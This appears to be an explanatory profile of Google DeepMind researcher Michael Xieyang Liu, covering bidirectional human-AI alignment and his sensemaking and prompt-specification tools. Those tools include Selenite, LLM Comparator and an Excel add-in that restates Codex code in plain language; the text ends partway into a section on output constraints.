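# Michael Xieyang Liu on bidirectional human-AI alignment and how users specify and make sense of AI behaviour

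## Who is Michael Xieyang Liu, and what is bidirectional human-AI alignment?

Michael Xieyang Liu (刘燮洋) is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. He studies two common difficulties people have with AI systems, telling them what to do and making sense of their output. In 2025 he helped organise two meetings on bidirectional human-AI alignment, the view that alignment has two linked parts: fitting AI to human values, and helping people understand, critique, work with and adapt to AI.

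Alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers mostly work on this by changing the AI, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Bidirectional alignment includes this work but adds that users also have to learn something for the interaction to go well.

### Career

Liu holds bachelor's degrees from the University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. At Michigan, according to his old student homepage, he did research with Walter Lasecki in the Crowds + Machines lab. He then spent six years at Carnegie Mellon University, where Brad Myers and Aniket "Niki" Kittur supervised his doctorate. He finished in August 2023 with a dissertation, *Tool Support for Knowledge Foraging, Structuring, and Transfer During Online Sensemaking*, about software that helps people research a question on the web. During his doctorate he also interned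 at Microsoft Research, where he gave a talk in August 2022 on the gap between how people phrase requests and the wording that code-writing models need.

After his doctorate, Liu joined People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google team founded by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry write in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023) that PAIR began in 2017 from the belief that AI will be more useful if its builders have people in mind from the start. Dixon and Terry led the team at the time, when it was part of Google Research. Wattenberg describes it as part of Google DeepMind. Liu lists Google DeepMind as his employer and Pittsburgh as his city in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, a January 2026 paper by Petridis, Liu and colleagues. He and Savvas Petridis contributed equally to that paper, and Terry is the last of its five authors.

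### Sensemaking, prompts and specifications

Sensemaking means gathering, organising and comparing information until one understands an unfamiliar subject well enough to act. Liu gives the examples of choosing a new car and choosing a JavaScript library (ready-made code for web pages). The buyer or programmer has to find the options, settle on criteria for comparing them, and collect and organise evidence from many web pages. Often they then have to justify the choice to someone else. People rarely follow these steps in order, because they can discover a new criterion late in the search and have to start again.

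Liu argues that people need to write down their understanding of a subject as it changes, but that browser tabs, documents and spreadsheets make it tedious to keep switching between collecting information and reorganising it. Even when someone makes a good comparison table, the next person can't easily tell whether to trust it, so they may start from scratch. During his doctorate, Liu built five systems to address these problems: Unakite, Crystalline, Wigglite, Strata and Selenite.

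The other half of his work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or code in response to a prompt. A prompt is a written request, along with any instructions that go with it. Liu is mostly interested in end users, people who use an AI system for their own task and did not build it. A specification is what an end user writes or sets to tell the system what result they want and how to produce it.

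Petridis and colleagues point out that a one-line prompt is enough for summarising an article or translating a paragraph, because the job is small and the user can look at the answer within seconds and reword the request. Users can't expect a prompt like "write me a new mobile app" to produce the particular app they have in mind, so programmers now write pages of goals, technical constraints, formatting rules and tests before they hand the job over. Petridis and colleagues reserve the word "specification" for these long documents, which other people call mega-prompts. If the AI then works for hours or days, the user also can't correct it by quick trial and error, and has to foresee the misunderstandings.

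### The framework

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, June 2024), a literature review, formally defines "bidirectional human-AI alignment" as a framework with two connected processes. *Aligning AI to humans* means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. *Aligning humans to AI* means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI, in order to support them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". "Humans" includes people who never use an AI system but whose lives it may affect.

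Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, led the project, and the 24 authors come from several universities, Google and Microsoft. They begin by objecting that research in machine learning and philosophy tends to treat alignment as a static, one-way task of making the AI's objectives match people's goals. They think this leaves out two things.

One reason is that many failures only show up in use. In earlier work, Shen and a co-author had found that explanations of an AI's decisions, which developers and researchers considered effective, did not help people spot the AI's errors in a realistic setting. The other is that using AI changes people. A study of writing assistants found that AI help altered how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants. If using AI changes what people need from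 it, aligning it once isn't enough.

These examples support the claim that alignment is a continuing process, but they don't show that people should do any of the adapting, which is a separate and more contentious claim.

The team began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, taken from leading venues in HCI, machine learning, natural language processing and related fields, and narrowed them to 411 using PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for systematic reviews. Thirteen researchers from different disciplines then labelled each paper by what it studied, developing both the labels and the framework together through repeated discussion. So the review is a good guide to what researchers had and had not studied, but it isn't an independent test of whether two directions is the right way to divide the subject. It concentrates on language models, and on their outputs rather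 than their internal workings. Its cut-off also predates most systems that now work unattended for hours.

#### What should AI be aligned with?

Before sorting the papers, the authors had to decide what counts as the goal of alignment, since researchers use words like "intentions" and "preferences" interchangeably. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they distinguish six candidates: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed desires, interests and values. These can conflict. If a smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, ordering them follows the smoker's instruction, intention and revealed preference. But it may go against what the smoker would want if fully informed, and it is almost certainly against the smoker's interest.

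Each candidate has a weakness. People can't specify a broad objective precisely enough in instructions, so the AI will probably pursue an approximation. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Shen and colleagues settle on values, in the plural, because groups hold different and sometimes contrary ones. They admit that this leaves open the hard problems of which values to choose and who chooses them.

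To make "values" less vague, they took the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and added a category for what people want from AI as a tool, which covers usability and human-likeness. This gave them a list of 69 example values. The collection had no papers on some of these values, including loyalty, health, family security and protecting the environment.

Liu's research does not quite fit this choice. When a person wants a tidy table or a working spreadsheet formula, their instructions and intentions matter much more than moral values. A definition that Shen and colleagues quote from Terry and co-authors fits his work better: alignment means getting an AI to produce the results that its maker or user wants, without unwelcome side effects.

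#### The four research questions

The authors organise the literature under four questions, two for each direction. On the side of aligning AI to humans, they ask:

- RQ1: which human values have researchers studied, and how do people specify them?
- RQ2: how can developers build those values into AI?

People can specify values explicitly by writing principles, rating answers or talking to the system. Developers can also infer values from behaviour, such as which options a user rejects, or simulate human feedback when real feedback is too expensive. They can then build these values in by changing the training data, the training process or how the finished model answers, for example with prompts. They can do this for all users or customise a system for one person or group. Shen and colleagues found that researchers had neglected the interactive methods. There was little work on implicit feedback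 or on customising AI as people use it, and far more automatic evaluation than evaluation with humans involved.

On the side of aligning humans to AI, they ask:

- RQ3: how might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI?
- RQ4: how do people and society change their behaviour in response to it?

RQ3 covers teaching people what AI can do, explaining its outputs, auditing deployed systems and adjusting how far people trust them. RQ4 is much wider, covering how people work with an AI assistant, delegate tasks to it and learn from an AI tutor, as well as AI's effects on creativity, privacy, education, jobs and social norms, and attempts to regulate it. This is so broad that "aligning humans to AI" can mean almost anything people do about AI, which makes the term less useful.

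Liu's two subjects, how users specify AI behaviour and how they make sense of it, span both directions of the framework. Making sense of AI is a category under RQ3. Steering a model with prompts falls under RQ2, while help with writing better prompts falls under RQ4. A user who rewords a request until the system gets it right is therefore both steering the AI and adapting to it. This overlap is a reasonable argument for studying the two directions together, but it also suggests that the border between them is blurry.

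### Who should do the adapting?

An obvious objection to "aligning humans to AI" is that if a system misinterprets people, the natural remedy is to fix the system. A framework that gives equal emphasis to changing people could let developers avoid responsibility, because any failure could also be blamed on a user who wrote a poor prompt or trusted a wrong answer. It would also shift work onto users. A company can fix a fault once for everyone, whereas a million users would each have to learn to work around it, which would be hardest for those with the least time or schooling.

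Parts of the review do read this way. Under RQ3, for example, the review says that when an AI is not aligned with humans, it is important to adjust people's confidence in it based on its capability and track record. That is sensible advice for someone who has to use the system, but it doesn't change the system itself.

Shen and colleagues answer this in their definition, which includes critiquing AI as well as understanding and adapting to it. They want people to think critically about AI instead of relying on it blindly, and they count auditing and looking for bias as part of aligning humans to AI. They also say the bidirectional view gives people the agency to identify and prohibit risky behaviour in deployed systems. On this reading, a person who is well aligned to an AI knows when to refuse its advice.

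This addresses the worry that users will submit to AI better than the worry that they will bear the effort of adapting to it. Someone who spends an afternoon learning to phrase requests for a badly designed system has still lost that time, however critical they have become. Their criticism shifts the burden back to developers only if developers have to act on it, which the definition doesn't require. In Liu's studies with Petridis and colleagues, professionals wrote rigid, exhaustive instructions for AI because they did not trust it to infer what they meant, as they would have trusted a colleague to do. Liu and his co-authors treat this as a reason to redesign the AI, though it could also be called successful adaptation. Their approach is probably the healthier way to use the framework.

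Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) later reworked the review into *Position*, a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Position* argues that researchers should define "alignment" explicitly and reflect on it critically, to account for a relationship that runs both ways and changes over time. The survey of over 400 papers now supports that argument. *Position* also changes the earlier wording slightly, from aligning humans *to* AI to aligning them *with* AI, and names three gaps in the literature: long-term interaction design, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding.

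"With" sounds less like an order. But the abstract describes the human direction as support for "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation", a phrase that leaves out critique. The abstract of the 2024 version left it out too. People who read only one of these abstracts will see the idea in the form that is easiest to object to.

### Liu's part in it

Michael Xieyang Liu is not an author of the review or the position paper. The Liu listed as an author is Yachuan Liu of the University of Michigan. The two are easy to confuse because Petridis and Terry, who wrote the 2026 study with Michael Xieyang Liu, are also listed.

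Liu's documented part in this work begins in 2025 with *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a proposal for a special interest group, a kind of open discussion session, at CHI, the leading HCI conference. He is fourth of the eleven authors. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that existing research is AI-centred, static and one-way. They aim to map the new area, propose a blueprint of its goals and challenges, and bring HCI and AI researchers together with social scientists.

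Around the same time, Liu was listed fifth of 15 organisers of a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The workshop began on 27 April, Pacific time. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe alignment as a reciprocal process in which people and AI systems both adapt over time, but the methods they list mostly concern the AI. They wanted work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and on interactive learning, so that AI systems can change as the world does. They also asked for ways to specify values, keep humans involved in training and evaluate alignment while it is being adjusted. The human direction appears mainly as a concern with societal effects. That is unsurprising at a machine-learning conference, but it means that "adaptation" in the workshop's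 description often refers to models that keep learning, whereas the human direction in the review is about people who keep learning.

Shen, Joyce Chai, Yang Li and Antoine Bosselut gave the opening remarks. The keynote speakers had quite different specialties. They included Been Kim, who works on explaining machine-learning models to people; the survey statistician Frauke Kreuter; Hung-yi Lee; Dan Bohus; and Richard Ngo, who writes about the long-term risks of AI. Brad Myers, Liu's doctoral adviser, also gave a keynote. He works on user interfaces and programming tools, including tools for people who are not professional programmers, which is close to Liu's early work. Ngo and Kreuter returned for a panel discussion with Pavel Izmailov and Tammy Masterson.

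Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and the CHI session filled its room with over 100 participants. They were proposing a follow-up, so they had good reason to stress demand, but the numbers are respectable for a term that was less than a year old.

Liu's place in these lists doesn't show what he contributed, and it would be a mistake to credit him with the framework. There is also no known statement by him alone on AI risk or governance.

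He is also not among the organisers of the follow-up, a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026 in Barcelona, although Myers is one of the eleven. Its plan again gave more weight to the human direction. The organisers complained that earlier alignment workshops had lacked the HCI community's voice, and asked which design mechanisms would let people shape, critique and correct AI systems as they use them. They planned talks by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and the HCI researcher Elizabeth Churchill, then group exercises in which participants would map out problems and draft short papers. One of the four themes was interfaces for steering AI, the part of the subject on which Liu has done most of his work.

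## How do his tools help people make sense of web pages and model outputs?

Liu's first sensemaking tools were for programmers who had to choose between several workable options. For *Unakite* (2019), Liu, Hsieh and colleagues interviewed 15 developers about such choices, and 13 said they were often swamped with options to compare. The developers usually started by looking for a quick answer, opened each candidate in its own browser tab, and only later worked out which criteria mattered.

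Hardly any of this work was reusable. Seven of the 15 didn't record their decisions anywhere, and another three only saved links in code comments. Whoever took over the code had to guess why its author had picked one option over another. Liu built five systems in response and is first author of the papers on all of them.

### Collecting and comparing web pages

Unakite is a browser extension that adds a comparison table beside the page. The user selects some text, or draws a box around part of the page, and drags it into the table as an option, a criterion or a piece of evidence for or against an option. Unakite keeps the original formatting and the source URL. It also gives the finished table its own URL, which a programmer can paste into the code's documentation.

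In a test of Unakite, 20 programmers built tables from Stack Overflow pages, some with Unakite and the others with Google Docs. Unakite users spent 25% of their time collecting and organising, against 44% for Google Docs users, which the authors report as a 45% reduction. Each task used a single page, so the study did not test the hardest part of the problem. In a second study, 16 programmers had to explain a choice someone else had made. They took an average of 115 seconds to give three valid reasons when they had a finished table, and 333 seconds when they read the original pages.

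That second result depends on the table being good. One participant pointed out that several thumbs-up icons might only mean that the table's author had found more favourable evidence, and people in the first study did record about twice as many positive ratings as negative ones. In *To Reuse or Not To Reuse?*, Liu, Kittur and Myers (2021) argue that readers need to judge whether the author's goal and circumstances match their own, how thorough the research was and how credible the sources are. Their system, Strata, records what the author does while researching and shows later readers signals based on that activity. In a user study, it made programmers faster and more accurate at deciding whether to reuse a table.

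Building the table still took a lot of manual work. In the 12-person study for *Crystalline* (2022), programmers using Unakite averaged 51 manual actions, mostly selecting snippets and putting them in the table. With Crystalline, the user mainly reads and corrects. The system takes options from page titles and headings, groups similar criteria, and uses signals such as how long someone spends on a passage to infer what to collect. Programmers made tables about 20% faster with Crystalline than with Unakite and with 60% less manual effort, and the tables were no worse.

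*Wigglite* (2022) still leaves users to choose what to save, but makes saving quicker. The user wiggles the pointer over a passage, or scrolls quickly up and down on a phone, and the system saves it. The same gesture can also record a rating for later sorting and filtering. In a lab evaluation, this cut the overhead of collecting and sorting information by 58% with no loss of accuracy.

### Selenite

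These four systems are less useful to a newcomer who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Selenite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which eight people used Unakite to research unfamiliar subjects. One participant, who was researching baby strollers, recorded "nimbleness" as a criterion from one passage and "steering" from another. She realised they were the same thing only when she found the word "maneuverability" in a third article, and she had to go back and merge all three.

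Selenite, another browser extension, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to give readers a list of criteria before they start reading. Liu is the first of six authors on the Selenite paper.

#### An example: choosing a stroller

The Selenite paper gives the example of Mirri, an expectant mother who knows nothing about strollers and opens a review of ten of them. Selenite sends the page's title and first five paragraphs to GPT-4, which identifies the topic as "best baby strollers". It then prompts GPT-4 for criteria that people often consider and that cover a broad range of perspectives. To keep the list from reflecting one narrow view, it then requests five more criteria at a time, each set different from the last. For strollers this produces 24 criteria with short descriptions, from safety and price to less obvious ones such as whether a car seat will fit. Mirri can edit the list or request more.

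Selenite gets the options differently, by having GPT-4 extract the names of strollers from the page itself, so the sidebar only lists products Mirri has come across. If GPT-4 had relied on its memory, it would have missed anything released after September 2021, when its knowledge ended. Liu and his co-authors assume that criteria go out of date much more slowly, which is reasonable for strollers but riskier for a new technology. They had also tried extracting criteria from the page, but different paragraphs produced different names for the same criterion.

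Selenite then connects the list to the article, using a smaller language model that estimates whether one statement follows from another. For each paragraph, the model scores how likely it is that sentences such as "This content discusses maneuverability" follow from the text. If a score is above 0.96, Selenite places that criterion's label above the paragraph. It can therefore recognise a criterion that the text only implies. Mirri can jump between the paragraphs on manoeuvrability to compare strollers without reading everything in between. If a paragraph is hard to follow, she can have GPT-4 highlight which phrases are favourable and which are not.

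When she reaches the end, Selenite lists the criteria she has read about and the ones she skipped, counting a paragraph as read if she spent at least two seconds on it. It also recommends further criteria to search for. To choose them, it looks for the set *G′* of *n* criteria that maximises

*β · w_V(G′) + w_E(G′)*

Here *w_V* measures how closely the criteria relate to those Mirri has focused on, *w_E* measures how much they differ from one another, and *β* sets the balance between the two. The system starts with the full list and repeatedly drops the criterion with the lowest score until two are left. For Mirri these are ease of assembly and the brakes, so she searches for articles about them.

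#### How well did it work?

Liu and his coauthors first checked the accuracy of Selenite's lists on ten topics, including washing machines, deep learning frameworks and tropical holidays. For each topic, two of them read the top five Google results and noted every option and criterion. Selenite extracted all the options correctly. Its lists included 95% of the criteria the two had found, and 80% of the criteria on its lists matched one of theirs. The match rate was lowest for birthday gifts, at 57%, partly because gift guides tend to describe everything as "fun" or "sweet" and offer few real criteria.

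They also checked Selenite's labels on 200 paragraphs. It caught 98% of the criteria the paragraphs mentioned, and 85% of its labels were correct. They had tuned it to give too many labels rather than too few, because they thought missing a relevant passage would be worse for a reader than checking an irrelevant one.

In the second study, 12 people each researched strollers and robot vacuums, one with Selenite and the other without any help. They read two articles on each topic and wrote down the criteria they had learned, with reasons, as if preparing to explain the topic to a friend. They could then search for more.

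| Average per person | With Selenite | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Valid criteria written down | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Share of those criteria that matched the authors' list | 98.8% | 78.4% |
| Share of the authors' list found | 73.0% | 30.4% |
| Additional searches | 2.0 | 0.3 |

These differences were all statistically significant, and participants also found the work less mentally demanding with Selenite. The time saving is fairly convincing. The near-doubling of criteria is harder to interpret, because Selenite users had a ready-made list while everyone else had to come up with their own wording. The researchers only counted criteria supported by evidence in the reading material, which rules out blind copying, but a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of strollers. The researchers didn't measure whether people made better choices.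 No group read the articles with a plain GPT-4 list beside them, so it's unclear how much the labels and navigation added.

In a third study, which had no comparison group, eight people used Selenite on two assigned topics and one of their own. Four went back to something they had already researched, and each found a criterion they had overlooked. One had already bought a mattress without considering how much it would transmit his partner's movements. Only three people tried the phrase-by-phrase analysis, perhaps because it took five to ten seconds.

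#### What if the overview is wrong?

People tend to rely too much on the first information they see about a subject, which psychologists call anchoring. Liu and his co-authors recognised that a poor list could therefore make readers miss things on the page.

They found no invented criteria in the accuracy check or in either user study. But they note that these were popular topics that probably appeared often in GPT-4's training data, and they expect worse results on specialised, new or confidential subjects. They also suggest that readers could use common sense to spot a false criterion. That seems plausible for strollers, but someone researching an unfamiliar medical treatment may not know enough to do so.

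A missing criterion is harder to notice than a false one. The 95% coverage is reassuring up to a point, but the researchers took their comparison list from the top search results, so the test can't detect an important criterion that all the popular reviews omit. The extra searches in the second study are evidence that Selenite encouraged people to look further. However, its recommendations come from the same GPT-4 list, so people who follow them may not find anything outside it.

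Participants' behaviour in the third study is more worrying. Three of the eight were hesitant at first and checked the labels by reading some paragraphs themselves. After that, participants tended to trust the labels and read only the paragraphs on criteria they cared about. No one requested more criteria, though they knew they could, and one person described the experience as "chilling in the passenger seat".

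This may have been sensible, given the tool's accuracy, but readers might well have behaved the same way if the list had had a serious gap. One way to find out would be to delete an important criterion and see whether readers still noticed it in the articles. The authors didn't try this, though they do call for research into reducing over-dependence and advise users to examine the overview carefully when the stakes are high. The accuracy figures apply to a 2023 model. A better one would probably leave fewer gaps, but it could also make people less likely to look for them.

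### LLM Comparator

People who build LLMs have a similar problem with the models' answers. To check whether a change has improved a model, they often use side-by-side evaluation, which compares two models' answers to the same prompts. This can involve thousands of pairs of long answers. For *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) spoke to more than 20 people at Google who did this work. Those evaluators could easily get an overall result, such as a 56% win rate, but they wanted to know why the model had won and on what kinds of prompt. Many were reading the answers in spreadsheets.

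Minsuk Kahng led the project. Liu is fourth of the ten authors on both this first version and the longer journal version, published in the January 2025 issue of a visualisation journal.

#### From ratings to reasons

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a third LLM as the judge. The journal version of *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at Google. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, writes an explanation and picks one of seven ratings, which the software converts to a score between 1.5 (A is much better) and −1.5 (B is much better). The order of the answers can bias the judge, and its ratings can vary between runs. The software therefore collects several ratings, swaps the order for half of them and takes the average. In the paper's example, an average above 0.25 is a win for A, one below −0.25 is a win for B and anything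 in between is a tie.

Suppose the six scores for one prompt are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average is 0.33, so A wins, even though two of the six scores favoured B. LLM Comparator shows this average in a table beside the two answers, along with a short summary of the judge's reasons, but the summary covers only the four scores that favoured A. The user has to click on the average to see that the scores disagreed.

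Charts next to the table break down the results by prompt category, such as coding or poetry, because a model can win overall and still do badly at one kind of task. They include 95% confidence intervals, since a category with only a few prompts can give a misleading score.

Another chart groups the judge's reasons into themes. An LLM reads a sample of reasons and proposes three to five themes, such as "is more concise". The software matches reasons to themes by similarity of meaning, then repeats the process on the unmatched reasons until it has ten themes. The chart shows how often the judge favoured each model for reasons in each theme. In a test on ten pairs of models, this method assigned reasons to themes more accurately than two standard clustering algorithms. However, the ten themes covered only 43% of the reasons, so a developer who relies on this chart could overlook more than half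 of them. The standard methods covered a similarly small share.

Users can also check the judge's reasons against the answers. If the judge often calls model B "more organized", a user can count how many of each model's answers contain bulleted lists. The tool also shows phrases that one model uses much more than the other. Kahng and colleagues give an example, with details changed for confidentiality, in which an engineer uses the tool to find that a new model does well on news prompts because the judge considers it more up to date. The old model often apologised for not having recent information. The engineer worries that the new one rarely apologises because it is making things up. The judge's ratings can't show whether it is, and the engineer asks a colleague who specialises in that problem.

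#### Did developers find it useful?

Six Google employees each tried the tool on an evaluation they had recently run, in a 45-minute session that included a tutorial and two short interviews. Two began by reading many individual answers, and one of them hid the scores and tried to predict them to see whether the judge was reliable. Three searched for faults they already knew about, such as needless refusals containing "I'm sorry". Others started from the charts. One noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, looked at the reasons about conciseness, then counted words and found irrelevant answers only one or two words long.

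In a later survey of 26 people, 18 said they often or always read individual prompts and answers, so the charts hadn't replaced reading. Twenty of the 24 who answered the relevant questions found the tool helpful for telling two models apart with confidence, but only 12 of the 26 were satisfied with its features for finding patterns. The survey went to people who had used the tool several times, so it probably missed those who tried it and gave up. Neither study compared the tool with a spreadsheet or checked whether users' conclusions about their models were correct. Usage at Google is stronger evidence that the tool met a need. Over 1,000 people there used it in its first five months, more than 100 of them for ten or more evaluations.

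The models in the examples are now old. The papers mention Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, as a typical baseline, and the main illustration in the journal version compares two small open models from the same year. The public demonstration compares two early versions of Google's open Gemma models, from 2024. The method doesn't depend on any of these models, and Google also suggests on its *LLM Comparator* page using it to compare two prompts for the same model. The public version is no longer maintained, and PAIR's *LLM Comparator* repository has been read-only since its owner archived it on 12 February 2026.

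## How do users learn to phrase a request and fix the form of the answer?

Liu has also studied the step before reading the output, when a person who knows what they want has to find words that an AI system will act on correctly. For example, there are many ways to ask a voice assistant for a two-minute timer, but only a few reliably work. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) study this problem in spreadsheets and call it abstraction matching. The user has to choose words at the level of detail that the system can reliably turn into the intended action, and the difficulty of doing so is the abstraction gap.

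Liu and Advait Sarkar contributed equally to *What It Wants Me To Say* and are the first two of its seven authors. Microsoft Research's page for the paper lists it as an honourable mention at CHI 2023.

LLMs made the problem less obvious. Older systems failed on unfamiliar wording, but an LLM produces some output for almost any request, so a badly worded one can lead to a plausible wrong answer. In a preliminary study, five spreadsheet users reworded a failed request about twice on average before giving up. One wondered whether plurals or capital letters had caused the failure.

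### Restating the code in plain language

Liu and his co-authors built an Excel add-in that sends the user's request and table to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. The add-in runs the Python code and shows the result in the spreadsheet. It hides the code from the user and translates it back into a grounded utterance, an editable plain-language restatement that should produce the same action if the user submits it. They call this approach grounded abstraction matching.

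In one example, a journalist named Sherry has a table of astronauts. One column lists each person's total hours in space and another lists their missions, separated by commas. Joseph Acaba has 3,307 hours and two missions, "STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz)", so he averages 3,307 ÷ 2 = 1,653.5 hours per mission.

Sherry types "calculate average mission length". Codex has to decide how to count missions, and it counts how often "STS" appears. STS is the label for space shuttle flights, so Acaba's Soyuz flight doesn't count and his average comes out as 3,307. Buzz Aldrin flew on Gemini 12 and Apollo 11, which gives a count of zero and an empty cell. Sherry notices the empty cells and reads the restated steps, which amount to:

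1. make a new column called "Mission Length"
2. divide the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions

She can now see the mistake. She changes the second step to count the commas and add one, then clicks a button to submit the edited steps as a new request. Codex writes new code, and Acaba's average becomes 3,307 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1,653.5.

The empty cells alerted Sherry. If every astronaut had flown on the shuttle at least once, each cell would have held a believable number, and she would have had to read the steps with no sign that anything was wrong.

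#### How the add-in writes the steps

The add-in uses program analysis, a set of fixed rules for working out what code does. It first identifies the kind of data each part of the code handles, because the same Python symbols can mean different things. In `df['Missions']`, the square brackets select a column, but in `df['Missions'].str[0]`, the last pair selects the first character of each entry.

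The add-in then matches each operation to a plain-language template and drops details that matter only in Python. It presents a chain of operations as a list of steps, but puts a calculation with two inputs, such as a division, on one line. The researchers had to choose words that suited both people and Codex. For example, they used "text" instead of the programmer's word "string" after checking that Codex still interpreted it correctly.

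To test whether the restatements were reliable, they submitted each one unchanged and compared the new results with the old. The results matched for 85.7% of 126 spreadsheet problems from Stack Overflow and 84.8% of 191 requests from their later experiment. The code itself matched less often, partly because Codex sometimes added harmless extra lines.

The match rate is below 100% because the fixed rules cover only the translation from code into words. Codex still has to turn the words back into code, and it can interpret them differently. Roughly one restatement in seven led to a different answer even though its wording hadn't changed. The test also checks only whether the answers match, so Sherry's "STS" step would pass if it produced the same wrong numbers twice.

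In one case from the experiment, the restated wording was ambiguous. Codex divided the hours by the number of commas and then added one, which would give Acaba 3,308 hours. The restated step ended with "from column Missions + 1", which doesn't make clear when to add the one. The participant put brackets around the count and resubmitted the steps. The new restatement was worded exactly like the old one, without the brackets, so the participant couldn't use it to confirm that the change had worked.

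### Did the restated steps help?

The experiment had 24 participants. Half used the add-in with restated steps, and the other half used a version with general advice on writing requests, which was to break the task into steps themselves, say what kind of result they expected and avoid relying on background knowledge. This was a tougher comparison than an add-in with no help.

Participants had to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculate the astronauts' average mission lengths, and find which houses met three conditions. The researchers made the instructions long-winded so that people would have to write requests in their own words. Everyone completed all three tasks.

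| Average per person | Restated steps | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests for the Super Bowl task | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Requests for the astronaut task | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Requests for the houses task | 4.50 | 2.42 |
| "Understandable and clear" (−2 to 2) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| "Easy for me to learn" (−2 to 2) | 1.50 | 1.83 |

None of these differences was statistically significant (for time, *p* = 0.13), nor were the differences in reported workload. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Participants were also thinking aloud, which makes the times less reliable. Still, these results give no sign that the restated steps made people faster or the add-in easier to use.

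#### How people dealt with failures

The researchers divided the sessions into 293 query episodes, each running from one request to the next. They identified 12 types of failure, which were about equally common in both groups. In the Super Bowl task, for instance, Codex sometimes counted games that New Orleans had hosted instead of games its team had won.

Failure was harder to notice when Codex made up the results instead of writing code to calculate them. One participant's column of average mission lengths began with three correct values (1,653.5, 190 and 167), but the fourth was 407 when it should have been 203.5, so checking only the first three rows would not have revealed the error. The add-in also had no calculation to restate, so the participant had no steps to inspect.

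The researchers also identified 16 strategies for rewriting requests, such as naming the columns to use or describing the calculation in more detail. The two groups used these strategies differently. In the houses task, Codex often checked only one or two of the three conditions, and people shown the restated steps were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it. Across all three tasks, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 for the other group. In the two longer tasks, they started over 3 times, compared with 10.

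Liu and colleagues report a very strong statistical difference between the two groups' mix of strategies (χ² = 70.3). Their published counts give that figure if one treats the advice group's numbers as a fixed baseline. A standard comparison, which allows for chance variation in both groups, gives a weaker but still significant result (χ² = 29.4, *p* ≈ 0.006). Both calculations treat each rewording as independent, though the same 24 people produced about 700 of them. Classifying the strategies also took a lot of judgement, as the two researchers initially agreed on only 57% of the episodes and settled the rest by discussion.

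#### Did people learn how to ask?

The paper's abstract claims that restated steps improve users' understanding of what the model can do and how to word requests to it. The paper also concludes that the steps increase confidence and trust. These claims rest mainly on what participants said while working and in interviews afterwards.

The comments are most convincing when they describe finding mistakes. One participant said she could see immediately from the steps that Codex had used the "Host City" column, so she knew to direct it to "Winner". This fits with how people built on partial answers.

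The evidence for learning is weaker. Seven of the 12 people shown restated steps picked up words or phrasing from them, and one described working out "what it wants me to say". But the researchers recorded only 7 cases of people typing a new request in the add-in's style, compared with 25 of people reusing its text. They didn't test whether people could write better requests once the steps were removed. The questionnaire item closest to measuring understanding had the same average in both groups.

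More trust isn't necessarily good unless people trust correct answers more than wrong ones, which the study didn't measure. Also, 14 of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, so they may have found steps such as "select rows where" easier to follow than most spreadsheet users would.

Restated steps look useful for debugging, but it's unclear whether they teach people to write better requests. If they do, the skill may not transfer to other products. The authors worry that users could have to learn a new "dialect" each time they switch to another company's software.

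### After Codex

Codex is now obsolete, and its failure rates are a poor guide to current models. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) tests an Excel agent on requests up to several paragraphs long and worksheets of up to 10,000 cells. The tasks include cleaning data, correcting formulas and making predictions. Users of such a system probably spend less time finding wording that works at all, although longer requests leave more room for missing requirements.

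Liu and his co-authors expected abstraction matching to remain a problem after Codex, because people would use better models for harder and riskier work. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It describes students who had to rephrase requests for code "many, many times". Only one of their strategies for rewriting a failed prompt, writing code in the prompt, was significantly related to how many problems they solved. Only twelve students used it.

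Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of restating code in *NaturalEdit*. They point out that the 2023 approach only works for a narrow range of operations. Their tool for professional programmers uses an LLM to summarise existing code instead of relying on hand-written rules. When a programmer asks for a change, the tool first shows how the summary would change. The programmer can correct this before the tool edits the code, so a misunderstanding can be caught earlier than it was for Sherry.

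Tang and colleagues found in a study of 20 developers that the tool improved their sense of understanding and control, but on a benchmark it performed about as well as simply giving the model an instruction. This resembles the 2023 result, in which people valued the restatement but didn't complete more tasks with it.

### Specifying the form of an answer

Even when a model interprets a request correctly, its answer may have the wrong form. A program that needs the single word "Positive" can break if the model adds an explanation. An output constraint is a requirement on the form or content of an answer, such as a maximum length or a fixed set of labels.

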